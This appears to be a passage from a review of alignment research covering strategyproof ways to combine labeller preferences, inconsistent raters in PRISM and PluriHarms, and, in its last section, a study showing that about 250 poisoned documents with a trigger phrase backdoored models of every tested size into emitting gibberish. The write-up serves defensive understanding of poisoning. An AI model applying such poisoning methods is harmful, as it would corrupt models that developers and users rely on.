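Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best average reward, however much data it has. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory and its extension to lotteries. If voters can rank three or more options in any order, a strategyproof rule can only follow one voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

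Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others. Another answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Choosing that answer gives a total reward of 9.9, but following any one labeller gives about 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does no better if many answers could have been the popular one, because the popular answer usually won't be one of the two.

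To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can vary each feature independently, for instance by making answers longer without making them less polite. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from its n comparisons, along with a region that probably contains the true weights.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across labellers. Since the weights are uncertain, do this for every combination of weights in the regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
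3. Score each possible model by its average reward under the least favourable medians in the set, and choose the model with the highest score.

If every feature can vary freely, the best model sets each feature as high or as low as possible, depending only on whether its median weight is positive or negative. Suppose three labellers assign weights of 2, −1 and −2 to answer length. The mean is −1/3, and the first labeller can make it positive by acting as if their weight were 4. The median is −1, and the first labeller can't change its sign by exaggerating.

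Honesty would be each labeller's best choice if the estimates were perfect, but with limited data, a lie might help by changing the sign of a median that is close to zero. The possible gain is of order √(d/n), times a factor that is small only if the labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of ways the model could behave. Covering only the best behaviour is not enough, because a liar may be pushing the model towards something else. Each labeller has to make four times as many comparisons to halve the possible gain.

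The bound on lost reward is much weaker, of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out a similar coverage factor. The second term is smaller than the first only when n exceeds k³, so 100 labellers would each have to make more than a million comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a lower limit for any method of only order √(d/n), so the number of comparisons actually needed may be far smaller.

The first term relies on the claim that the median weight approaches the mean as the number of labellers grows. This is true if weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers have a weight of −0.1 on answer length and 40 have a weight of 1, and the model can set length anywhere from −1 to 1. The median is −0.1, so the algorithm makes answers as short as possible, for a total reward of −34. The longest answers would give +34. Adding more labellers in the same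 proportions changes neither the median nor the mean.

### Random dictators and votes on each question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, leaving aside how to estimate those preferences. They keep the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features and study a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers.

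In *voting by issues*, the developer decides each question separately, based only on which answer each person prefers. The rule can be a majority vote or any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. People cannot gain by exaggerating, because the strength of their preferences doesn't count. They also cannot trade a loss on one question for a win on another, because each vote affects only one question.

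A *random dictatorship* picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the answer that person prefers. It is equivalent to a vote in which an answer with 60 percent of the weight wins 60 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model, rather than a separate one for each person, can give everyone the same expected reward as the random dictatorship by choosing its answers with suitable probabilities. The match can be exact or as close as the developer likes.

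Majority vote and random dictatorship can both badly neglect a minority with strong preferences. In the example with 60 and 40 labellers, suppose the model must choose between the shortest and longest answers. A coin toss gives a total reward of 0 on average. Majority vote always picks the short answer, which gives −34. Random dictatorship picks it 60 percent of the time, which averages −6.8. The researchers prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit relative to the reward it achieves.

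Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible reward when tested on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. The loss was limited because the data had no small groups with intense preferences facing large, mildly opposed majorities. Even so, random dictatorship left some of the 2,387 people who judged language model answers worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximises total reward.

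Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF that pools all the labels is strategyproof if labellers make no random errors and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The methods in the earlier examples were open to manipulation because they estimate how strongly each labeller feels and add up the results, so labellers can gain by exaggerating. Pooled labels without errors show only which answer each labeller prefers, as in voting by issues. If honest choices are noisy, labellers can exaggerate again, for example by always choosing an answer they would honestly choose 55 percent of the time. The result also assumes that the model picks answers according to the learned probabilities, so it need not hold for a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

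### Labellers who contradict themselves

All these rules assume that labellers have stable preferences to report or misreport. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption using PRISM and PluriHarms, two public collections of ratings on a scale of up to 100. They looked for people who had rated very similar material more than once.

In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36 percent of 673 pairs. The 36 percent figure overstates the inconsistency because some of the paired requests differed in harmfulness. Among pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29 percent differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

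Removing inconsistent raters can change the result even if nobody is lying. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the effect of removing these raters. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

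More consistent raters are not necessarily right, since someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent. The finding still matters for strategyproof rules, because a median or a vote by issues gives a careless answer as much weight as a considered one.

Publicly verifiable groups would not help a developer much in screening raters for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency. The developer would need to know which ratings came from the same person and ask that person some questions twice.

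### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Language models get most of their knowledge from text that developers collect from the open web, where anyone can publish and one person can run many sites. Robustness guarantees for such data usually allow for a share ε of false records. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on that share.

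The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a short trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran each test three times, for a total of 72 models. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. Together, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

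| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned text needed for the attack to succeed fell as the training data grew. If that share had stayed constant, the attacker would have needed more than 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. A developer who assumed that at most 1 percent of the largest model's text was false would be allowing for 2.6 billion false tokens, about 6,000 times as many as the attack used.

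A guarantee that covers such a small share can hold even when the attack succeeds. Most guarantees for corrupted data limit a model's average error on ordinary cases. The poisoned models behaved normally on ordinary text, which almost never contains the trigger, so their average error hardly changed. To rule out this attack, a guarantee would have to cover inputs that the attacker chooses and state the number of poisoned documents, rather than the share, that the training method can withstand.

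Knowing which site each document came from would help only a little. A developer could limit how much text it takes from any one site, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents could spread them across 250 sites. The study tested only one simple behaviour and no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models or subtler kinds of harm.
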